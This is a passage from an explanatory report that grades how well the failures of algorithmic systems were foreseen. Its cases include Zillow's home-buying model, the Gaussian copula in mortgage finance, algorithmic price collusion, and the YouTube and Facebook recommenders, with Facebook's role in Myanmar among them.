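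The mechanism of this failure was foreseen, because almost the same thing had happened before. The SEC's January 2010 proposal had described how, in December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The SEC concluded that an automatic check on the order before it reached the market would have prevented the loss. The Chicago Fed letter describes a 2007 case in which a trader at Morgan Stanley entered an order for $10.8 billion instead of $10.8 million.

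Citigroup had partly applied the lesson. Its automatic checks, which British rules by then required, stopped more than half of the order. Because the algorithm sold gradually, less than 1% of what it received had been sold by the time the trader intervened. But the Financial Conduct Authority found that no control rejected the whole order, although it was more than 7,000 times the intended size. The system showed the trader a pop-up list of warnings, which the trader could dismiss without scrolling down to read them all.

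## Company records and market studies of pricing models

Unlike Citigroup's software, which traded at prices other people had set, a pricing model sets the price, and people with their own information then decide whether to accept it. A model that is right on average can steadily lose money if the people who accept its prices are mostly those who benefit from its errors.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs a property website known for the "Zestimate", an automatic estimate of what a home is worth. In April 2018 it began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. An owner asked for an offer online, and Zillow priced, bought, repaired and resold the home. The company planned to earn its money from fees, and aimed to keep its gain or loss on each home within 2%.

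On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the service. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. Fortune (2021) reported that the company owned 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy 8,200 more. At the top of the forecast, the loss comes to

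($304 million + $265 million) / 18,000 ≈ $31,600 per home

Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), and a quarter of its staff lost their jobs in the closure.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, which he said had proved far less predictable than the company expected. A second reason, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, was that the service could be consistently profitable only at a size that would have tied up too much capital. Shareholders who sued the company blamed managers for overriding the model.

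### How a model that is right on average can overpay

Suppose that 90 homes look identical in the property records and a model values each at $300,000, but 30 are worth $280,000, perhaps because of a noisy road, 30 are worth $300,000 and 30 are worth $320,000. The model is right on average, so a company offers $300,000 for every home. The owners know what their homes are worth. All the owners of the cheapest homes accept, as do half the owners in the middle group, and the owners of the best homes refuse. The company ends up with 45 homes worth about $286,700 on average.

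Economists call this adverse selection. Now suppose that managers want more homes and raise every offer by 5%, to $315,000. The rest of the middle group accepts too:

| | Offer of $300,000 | Offer of $315,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 45 | 60 |
| Average value of homes bought | $286,700 | $290,000 |
| Overpayment per home | $13,300 | $25,000 |
| Total overpayment | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
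| Average value of homes whose owners refused | $313,300 | $320,000 |
| Gap between that value and the offer | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Zillow judged its accuracy by the measure in the last row. The shareholders' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) quotes Zillow's chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, as saying on television in February 2021 that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. Zillow's chief operating officer made the same point to investors in March.

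This check covered only the homes that Zillow did not buy. In the example, its result also improves when the company overpays by more, because a higher offer is closer to the value of the best homes. Humphries's figure could also be harmless. If most owners refused for reasons unrelated to price, adverse selection was weak and the offers were accurate. Only the resale prices of the homes Zillow bought could show which explanation was right, and in early 2021 a fast-rising market was making those prices look excellent.

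### What economists had written

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) described this problem eleven months before the closure, for companies that buy homes by algorithm, including Zillow, Opendoor and Offerpad. An owner will accept a lower price for a quick sale, but a company that buys quickly has no time to learn what the owner knows about the view, the neighbours or the light.

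The evidence came from sales in five US markets between 2013 and 2018, including more than 6,000 purchases and sales by these companies. A home's recorded features, postcode and sale date explained over 80% of the variation in the companies' prices, compared with 68% for everyone else. Other buyers were evidently using information that the algorithms left out. Among the homes they bought, the companies earned their lowest returns on those that were hardest to price, and they bought none from the hardest quarter of all homes.

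The economists then built a mathematical model of the market and fitted it to these figures. In the model, the companies had about 5% of sales. When the economists gave them perfect information about each home and changed nothing else, the companies' share rose to 20%. When the companies had to take 90 days to buy, their share fell to almost nothing. Their advantage was therefore speed, but the errors that came with it limited their share of the market.

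The paper predicted the mechanism well, but it did not predict that Zillow would fail. It concluded that such companies could make money on homes that are easy to value and quick to sell, so a manager at Zillow who read it would have learned which homes to avoid. It also found that the companies were mostly keeping to those easier homes. They paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes and resold at a 1.6% premium, which left a margin of about 5% before costs.

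Later accounts made the prediction sound stronger. One of the economists writes on Columbia Business School's website that his work anticipated Zillow's exit, and that a valuation error of just over 5% can be enough to draw in the wrong sellers. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), an article for Stanford's business school, another of the economists, Amit Seru, gives two reasons for the failure. Zillow had moved into less standard homes, which the paper's argument covers. It had also bid more for standard homes than its own model's valuations, which is a different kind of mistake.

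### The model's error and the managers' decision

The model's first known error in this period was pricing homes too low. Zillow made 5.5% per home before interest in the first quarter of 2021, well above its 2% limit, and it was missing its targets for purchases. A former data scientist quoted in the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* says the company decided it was underestimating how fast prices were rising. Zillow had lost customers because of its low offers and fallen further behind Opendoor, its main rival.

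In the spring Zillow began an effort to catch up that staff called Project Ketchup. It added "overlays" to its offers, which were automatic increases of up to 7% on top of the figure from the algorithm and the company's own pricing analysts. *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2022), an order in the suit from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, puts the alleged average increase across all markets at 4% to 8% between about June and August. In the appeal, whose rulings Zillow Group (2026) reprinted for the Supreme Court, the company argued that it had not revealed the overlays until 9 and 17 November 2021, so it does not seem to dispute that it used them.

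The alleged increases were roughly as large as the entire loss Zillow expected on its homes, which Fortune reported as 5% to 7%. They would also have erased the 5% margin that such companies had earned in earlier years. Some increase was sensible because the model's prices had been too low. Zillow's mistake was to base the size of the increase on profits from homes bought months earlier, when prices were climbing quickly, and apply it to homes it would sell months later.

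Zillow also saved money by ordering fewer repairs and paying less for them. Contractors began to refuse the work, and unsold homes piled up. The complaint cites a report that each home cost about $225 a day to hold, so a delay of three months would add

90 × $225 ≈ $20,000

to the cost of a home. None of this has to do with the accuracy of a pricing model. No public figures divide the total loss between adverse selection, the overlays, the forecast of the market and the backlog, and both sides had an interest in the answer. Unpredictable prices were a less embarrassing explanation for Zillow than reckless managers, while the shareholders needed someone to have misled them.

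What Zillow's staff foresaw is less clear. One former employee told the shareholders' lawyers that people throughout the company knew its offers exceeded what the homes were worth, and journalists heard similar accounts. These accounts are anonymous and were given after the collapse, so they do not count as warnings made at the time. The overpayment was still foreseeable, because Zillow could have raised its offers in three or four cities, waited for the resale prices and compared them with those in other cities. Instead it raised its offers everywhere at once. Managers followed a dashboard that showed offers, acceptances and purchases every day. Purchases were a proxy objective, and higher offers were bound to increase them.

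Outside analysts noticed that Zillow was overpaying for homes before the company said so. On 4 October 2021, analysts at RBC warned that it had paid too much for homes in Phoenix. At the end of the month, analysts at KeyBanc found, simply by comparing asking prices with purchase prices, that most of the homes it held were worth less than it had paid.

On 5 October 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's objection to a class action, according to the docket in *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Later that month, Zillow agreed to settle the five-year-old suit, Bishop (2026) reported in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping*. The settlement still needs a judge's approval. Earlier rulings concerned whether the case could go ahead, not whether the allegations were true.

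### The Gaussian copula

Zillow priced homes one at a time, whereas banks and rating agencies in the years before 2007 had to judge how likely thousands of mortgages were to default together. Banks pooled the loans and sold claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer took the first losses, and the top layer lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted. The value of the top layer therefore depended on how closely the defaults were linked, and there was little historical data to measure that.

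In 2000 the quantitative analyst David Li proposed a convenient method in *On Default Correlation*. It used a Gaussian copula, a formula that joins separate risks into one joint risk. The simple version that became common in the market gives each loan a score

X = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z

where *M* is a shared influence such as the state of the economy, *Z* is the borrower's own luck, and both follow the bell curve. A loan defaults if its score falls below a cutoff, which the user picks to match the average default rate. The correlation ρ controls how much the shared influence matters. If ρ is 0 the loans default independently, and if it is 1 identical loans all default together or not at all.

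Take a very large pool in which 5% of loans default on average, and a top layer that loses money if more than 20% do. The formula gives these chances of a loss:

| Average default rate | Correlation ρ | Chance that the top layer loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 6.3% |

Tripling the correlation makes the loss more than eleven times as likely, so a small mistake about ρ can make a risky investment look almost perfectly safe. Using one number also assumes that every pair of loans is equally correlated, and that the correlation is no stronger in a slump than in a boom. The bell curve adds the less obvious assumption that, unless the correlation is perfect, events are closer to independent the more extreme they are. But a nationwide fall in house prices pushes many borrowers towards default at once.

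Statisticians pointed out this last weakness before Li's paper appeared. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, circulated in 1999, Paul Embrechts, Alexander McNeil and Daniel Straumann showed that two sets of risks can have the same individual risks and correlations and still differ greatly in how often the worst outcomes coincide. In 2001 Rüdiger Frey, McNeil and Mark Nyfeler applied this to lending in *Copulas and Credit Models*. When they replaced the Gaussian copula with another that had the same correlations, very large numbers of defaults became much more likely.

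Li gave a less specific warning in September 2005, when he told Mark Whitehouse of the *Wall Street Journal* that few people understood the essence of the model, and that the danger came when people believed everything it produced. Whitehouse was writing about an event that May that looks like a precursor to the much larger losses that followed. After rating agencies downgraded the debt of General Motors and Ford, different layers of corporate debt pools moved in ways that traders using the standard model had not expected, and some hedge funds lost heavily on positions they had thought were balanced. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

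Li therefore foresaw this kind of failure about two years ahead. The statisticians foresaw part of the mechanism six to eight years ahead, but they were writing about risk in general and corporate loans, and had no particular reason to mention American house prices. The formula was not the only cause of the crisis. In the table, doubling the default rate does more damage than tripling the correlation, and forecasters had estimated default rates from years in which house prices mostly rose, an error that even a perfect copula would not have corrected.

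The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed specialists who worked with the formula and found that many had known its defects well. They kept using it because it was quick, because everyone else quoted prices in its terms, and because banks had built their accounts around it.

### Algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Competing sellers sometimes agree to keep prices high, which is illegal. Two 2015 papers by legal scholars, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke's *Artificial Intelligence and Collusion* and Salil Mehra's *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller*, argued that software could keep prices high without an agreement. A program can track a rival's prices constantly and match any cut at once. The rival then gains nothing by cutting, so both prices stay high. Competition law targets agreements between people, and here there might be none. Ezrachi and Stucke distinguished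 this from a case in which competitors all let one supplier set their prices.

Critics replied that cooperation is hard even for people who can talk to each other, and that nobody had shown a program learning it unaided. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in 2020. They simulated two firms that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. In each period a program picked one of 15 prices, and it could recall only the last price that each firm had charged. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and a table of

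225 × 15 = 3,375

estimates of long-run profit, one for each price in each situation. After every period the program adjusted one estimate in the light of what it had just earned. It chose at random a great deal at first and hardly ever later on. The programs could not communicate, and their only goal was their own profit.

The economists measured the outcome on a scale where 0 is the profit under full competition and 1 is the profit if the two firms acted as a monopoly:

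(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9, falling to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. To check whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, the economists forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both returned to the old level, much as a cartel punishes a member that cheats. As in the flash crash of 2010, testing either program alone would have revealed nothing wrong with it.

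The most obvious objection is that the programs learn too slowly. In a typical run they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which at one price a day is more than 2,300 years. Calvano and his co-authors answered that a firm could train its program in simulation first, but the program would then meet rivals unlike those it had trained against. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the algorithm and saw no immediate reason for alarm. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that the result depends heavily on how the programs are designed. When their programs also calculated what they would have earned at the prices they had not chosen, prices ended up much closer to the competitive level. The simulations show that the predicted mechanism can occur, but they do not establish how often it would.

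Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied pricing software in a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. German petrol stations report their price changes to a public database, and pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. The economists did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps and with faster responses to rivals. In the 2020 version of the study, margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at those without a local competitor. Where two stations shared a market, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by about 28% if both did.

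That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station read demand, since a lone station would have benefited too. Margins also took about a year to rise, as expected if the programs were learning. But the economists inferred adoption from behaviour and could not examine the software itself. They measured the effect that the legal scholars had predicted, but researchers have observed the punishment thought to sustain it only in simulations.

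### RealPage and shared data

The best-known legal case concerns the other possibility that Ezrachi and Stucke described. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on their leases and that it used the pooled data to push rents up. The plaintiffs later added several large landlords to the suit. In this account, the landlords share information through a common supplier, so no program has to learn cooperation by itself.

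In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data if it was at least a year old. The settlement needed court approval and included no admission of wrongdoing. In October 2025 New York passed a law against software that coordinates rents between landlords. A California law in effect since January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that two or more businesses share and that draw on competitors' data. Two firms whose separate programs each learned to keep prices high, as in the simulations, would fall outside the settlement and probably outside both laws.

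RealPage's software is also a doubtful example of a failure. If the government is right, landlords paid for it to raise rents, and it did what its makers intended.

### Grading the three cases

| Failure | Who foresaw it | Grade | How long before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow: sellers accept the offers that are too high | Buchak and colleagues | In mechanism | 11 months before the closure |
| Zillow: managers raise offers too far | No dated warning known | Foreseeable | |
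| Gaussian copula: users trust it too much | Li | In kind | About 2 years |
| Gaussian copula: extreme losses coincide | Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann; Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler | Part of the mechanism | 6 to 8 years |
| Pricing programs keep prices high without an agreement | Ezrachi and Stucke; Mehra | In mechanism | About 2 years before the software spread in Germany |

Li knew the copula better than anyone but gave the vaguest of these warnings. The outsiders did better because their predictions followed from general results about sellers, probabilities and competition, which they could apply without seeing a company's code. But their warnings were hard to act on because none gave the probability of failure, and each applied to every firm using the method, including Opendoor, which bought homes by algorithm and survived. Zillow and Opendoor fared differently in 2021 partly because of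 a decision about how much to add to each offer, which no theory of pricing models could have predicted.

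## Leaks, audits and field experiments on content recommenders

A content recommender chooses and orders the posts or videos that each person sees. Critics blame recommenders for ethnic hatred, political extremism and depression among teenagers, all of which also have other causes. Zillow learned what its pricing errors cost when it resold the homes, but companies that run recommenders get no comparable figure. The main dispute is often whether a recommender failed at all, whereas nobody disputes that something failed after an air crash. One therefore has to check a prediction about recommenders against measurements before grading it.

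### How a feed ranks posts

Each time someone refreshes Facebook's News Feed, software gives every available post a single score for that person and sorts the posts by score. More than 10,000 signals can affect the score, according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. In simplified form, the software predicts the chance that the person will respond in various ways, multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

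score = a × P(like) + b × P(emoji reaction) + c × P(comment)

Suppose that three posts compete for the top of one person's feed. If every response counts for one point, a friend's holiday photo comes first. In December 2017 Facebook staff set the weights at 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry", and 30 for a substantial comment, according to an internal note that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Those weights reverse the order:

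| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Recipe | 20% | 3% | 2% | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Insult to a politician | 5% | 10% | 5% | 0.20 | 2.05 |

The person's tastes are the same in both columns. The score also doesn't depend on what a comment says, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. YouTube's recommender optimizes for viewing time instead. Both targets are proxy objectives, and Goodhart's law suggests that either will become less reliable once people start making posts and videos to suit it.

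### Predictions of bubbles and extremes

In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people who could choose all their own news would mostly hear opinions like theirs and become more extreme. He was writing before Facebook existed, about readers who did much of the filtering themselves. The activist Eli Pariser applied the worry to software in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), arguing that personalised feeds and search results would hide opposing views without anyone noticing.

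In about 2017 and 2018, Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, and the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the stronger claim that YouTube led viewers towards ever more extreme videos because these kept them watching. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* summarises Tufekci's examples, in which videos of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign led to white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and videos of Bernie Sanders led to claims that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001.

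Sunstein foresaw a type of failure, and Pariser described part of a mechanism. Chaslot and Tufekci also named the system, but they thought it was already failing, so they were diagnosing a problem as much as forecasting one. None of the four quantified the effect, so it is hard to say what result would have proved them wrong.

### Tests on YouTube

The simplest test is to create automated accounts, have them follow YouTube's recommendations and record where they end up. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 for very left-wing to +1 for very right-wing. As very left-wing accounts followed the recommendations, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79. For very right-wing accounts, it moved from 0.77 to 0.79. The recommendations matched each account's politics, as Pariser would have expected.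 They also became more extreme, as Tufekci would have expected, but only by 2% of the scale for the left-wing accounts and 1% for the right-wing ones.

Measuring average slant can miss other problems, such as the promotion of conspiracy videos. A preregistered study cited in the paper on disinformation found that YouTube was liable to promote these even after fairly innocuous searches. Audits also can't show whether recommendations make a person's viewing worse. A program that accepts every recommendation may end up at partisan videos, but a person with the same history might have chosen worse ones without any recommendations.

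Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, dealt with this by giving their automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. They chose 125 viewers from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Most of the 125 favored far-right videos, although such histories made up only about 1% of the full sample.

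For each real viewer, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the viewer had chosen. The other three followed recommendations. One picked the top video in the sidebar, another picked a random video from the sidebar, and the third picked a random video from the homepage.

The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the person had. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline gap was 0.016 to 0.047 points, on a partisanship score that they chart from −0.24 to 0.24. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened it by another 0.002 to 0.003 points. Forty such videos would add

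40 × 0.002 = 0.08 to 40 × 0.003 = 0.12

so the recommender moderated the heaviest viewers most. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations nearly vanished from the sidebar within 30 videos, though they lingered on the homepage.

Records of what people actually watched lead to the same conclusion. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies in which average viewing of radical videos did not rise over time or during a session, and closely matched what the same people read elsewhere on the web. Chen and co-authors combined a national sample with browser plug-ins. According to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they found that viewing of extreme videos was fairly rare and was associated with hostile sexist attitudes, and that the viewers tended to subscribe to the channels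 concerned. This does not show how the viewers first found those channels. Rare viewing can also still involve many people. *Systematic review*, which covers 23 studies of YouTube, includes one in which 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel, and YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States.

YouTube made substantial changes to its recommender in 2019. The bots ran on the later system, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old one, so they cannot test what Chaslot and Tufekci described. An earlier study by Hosseinmardi's team used browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and found no general drift towards the extremes, but such records show only what people watched, not what YouTube offered them.

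The radicalisation warning therefore looks like a false alarm about viewers in general, though it may have been right about a small group of viewers before 2019. The warning was also effective if public criticism made YouTube change its system.

### Experiments on political opinions

To test whether ranking changes what people think, academics working with Meta (then Facebook) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other studies of Meta's platforms found that like-minded content was common, as Sunstein and Pariser had predicted, but they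 also found no effect on attitudes. In YouTube experiments published in 2025, short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited effects.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching ranking off might be the wrong test, because its effects could outlast it. In the summer of 2023 they ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and 24% of the participants were using the chronological feed at the start. The researchers assigned people to one or the other at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had:

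| | Switched ranking on | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the changes in the right-hand column is statistically significant. The likely reason for the difference is that ranking led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. If so, the null result on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 is only weak evidence that ranking had never affected their users, because most of them had been reading ranked feeds for years. The X result is not evidence that ranking did affect them, since X had a different owner and algorithm.

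The effects on X were small. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching ranking on moved people's answers by 0.12 standard deviations. That estimate depends on the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed, who may not be typical because that feed was not X's default. Switching ranking on or off did not affect party allegiance or dislike of the other party. However, another independent team used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down within X's ranked feed, and this changed how people felt about their political opponents.

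These results fit none of the early forecasts well. On X, ranking moved opinion towards conservative positions and did not measurably increase polarisation. Sunstein and Pariser had expected people to become more entrenched in their existing opinions, which would drive left and right apart.

### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

Facebook's own staff could see the weights and run experiments on them. In 2017, people commented, liked and shared less than before, and the company's data scientists never established why. At the end of that year, Facebook took little more than a month to build a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which supplied the weights 1, 5 and 30 in the example above. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

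Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful to give and receive, and ran three tests of the new measure on some of its users, at various strengths. The sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out to Metz that the note describing this work does not mention asking people about the content of the posts. Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced the change in January 2018 in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri 2018). He promised more posts that start conversations and said that Facebook would go on demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. The company had therefore foreseen at least the crudest attempts to game the new measure.

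In late 2017, before the launch, an employee asked on an internal message board whether counting emoji reactions five times as much as likes would fill the feed with controversy. The employee reasoned that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, but a shocking political headline would attract angry reactions and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that the company was working to address engagement bait.

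Like the Boeing engineer's email about a single sensor, this was a question. But the engineer had asked how the software worked, whereas the Facebook employee already knew and traced the path from one weight to the harm. The question therefore amounts to a prediction about this particular system, although it gave no odds. Making it required only knowledge of the weights and some familiarity with Facebook. An earlier sign of trouble had also appeared in another part of the site. Amnesty International (2022) quotes an internal presentation from 2016 that attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's own recommendation tools.

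On its own measures the change worked. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. The complaints came from people who were watching something else:

- In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that its most divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them.
- In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the pattern held for many other publishers.
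- In April 2019 researchers reported complaints from political parties in several European countries. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change.

Some of this testimony is self-interested. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), and politicians who run negative campaigns have good reason to blame an algorithm. Outside researchers also found that Republican groups' posts had gained from late 2018 onward, but they told Engadget that they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm (*Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*).

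Facebook's data are more convincing. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. The employee had asked about a real fault, and the company took nearly three years to remove it.

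Part of the delay came from managers judging repairs by MSI, the same faulty measure the repairs were meant to fix. In April 2020 a team leader, Anna Stepanov, proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already made that change for civic and health topics, where early tests had reduced false content. She wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

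In 2019 a data scientist found another fault that nobody seems to have anticipated. Facebook often limited the spread of harmful posts by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. Half a billion is still far above a few hundred, so the penalty did not hold back the posts at the very top. The fault was foreseeable, because anyone who had tried the penalty on the highest scores would have noticed it.

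Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded that the world's divisions had been growing for decades and that a ranking change was not their source. Nobody has shown that the change had a lasting effect on politics, but the documents establish that the weights put more anger and falsehood into people's feeds, as the employee had predicted.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, that drove about 700,000 people out of the country. The United Nations accuses the army of mass killing, rape and arson, which the government denies. For years before the operation, people had used Facebook to call for violence against the Rohingya. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) describes a series of warnings that the company received.

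Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, met a Facebook vice president in November 2013, 45 months before the operation began. From March 2014 the researcher Matt Schissler gave officials specific examples, including a Burmese-language page with a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims". In July 2014, in a precursor on a far smaller scale, two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and the government briefly blocked the site. Schissler spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015. Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, also spoke at the headquarters to "sound the alarm", as he put it.

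Some of this evidence comes from critics' memories, and the rule about dated documents should exclude it. But Reuters saw emails and messages from the time, and Facebook does not dispute that people warned it. Mia Garlick, its policy director for the region, said in 2018 that the company had been "too slow to respond".

Most of the warnings concerned moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break the rules. In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese. In 2015 it had about four, for 7.3 million users in Myanmar, or

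7,300,000 / 4 ≈ 1.8 million users per reviewer

Facebook's form for reporting posts in Myanmar was in English. Activists spent six weeks trying to get one threatening post removed, and eventually learned that Facebook had refused because they had reported the photograph and not the comment above it. People had foreseen this particular failure of moderation and described it to the company, some of them more than two years ahead.

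Outsiders could see the posts but not the scores used to rank them. Madden later told Amnesty International that the activists had pointed out how fast dangerous posts spread but had not described the problem in terms of algorithms. The best early clue came after the Mandalay riots, when activists and Facebook produced stickers that users could post in reply to hate speech. Schissler recalled that Facebook's software counted the stickers as engagement and so showed the hateful posts to more people. This is the same mechanism as in the three-item example. Facebook's engineers could have worked it out beforehand from the ranking formula, but no document from the time seems to show that anyone did.

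Amnesty International concludes that Facebook's ranking substantially contributed to the 2017 violence in Myanmar. The evidence for amplification is good, but most of it is from after 2017. In 2020, Facebook found that more than 70% of the views of a video by U Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk it had banned two years earlier, came from its own automatic suggestions. The evidence for 2017 itself is mainly testimony from people who remember their feeds. The army also had hundreds of staff running pages and fake accounts, and its commander's page had over 1.3 million followers, so his posts would have reached a large audience even in a chronological feed. The warnings about ranking before 2017 count as foresight of the general kind of harm.

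Facebook's own account of its role in Myanmar is mostly about moderation. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, agreed that Facebook had not done enough and said it had added 99 reviewers who spoke local languages. He also promised to reduce the spread of sensational posts, which is a change to ranking. As evidence of progress, he reported that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 hateful posts in three months and had found 63% of them itself, up from 13% in late 2017.

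That percentage leaves out every hateful post that nobody found. So does the figure Zuckerberg gave the US Senate in 2020, when he said that Facebook itself identified about 94% of the hate speech it took down. An internal document from around July 2019 estimated that the company acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true. Out of 100,000 hateful posts, Facebook would act on 2,000 and find 1,880 of those before any user reported them, and the other 98,000 would stay up. Because so many stay up, the order in which the feed shows posts matters a great deal.

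In 2022, Amnesty International asked Meta when it had first learned of the risks from its ranking. Meta did not answer, saying that it could not discuss the years before 2017 because of litigation.

### Verdicts on harm to young users

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. Another verdict had come the day before in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the Los Angeles award at $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July. It disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

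MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. Design includes notifications and other features as well as ranking, so the verdict does not isolate the recommender's part in the harm. The jurors also knew what had happened to the young woman, and their verdict does not by itself establish what staff had predicted.

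The best-known dated evidence of what staff knew is an internal slide from 2019, leaked in 2021, which stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it did harm. Even at face value, the slide reported what girls were already telling the company nine years after Instagram's launch. It gets none of the three grades because it shows that staff had detected a problem, not that they had foreseen it.

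## Experiments and counts of how many failures are identified in advance

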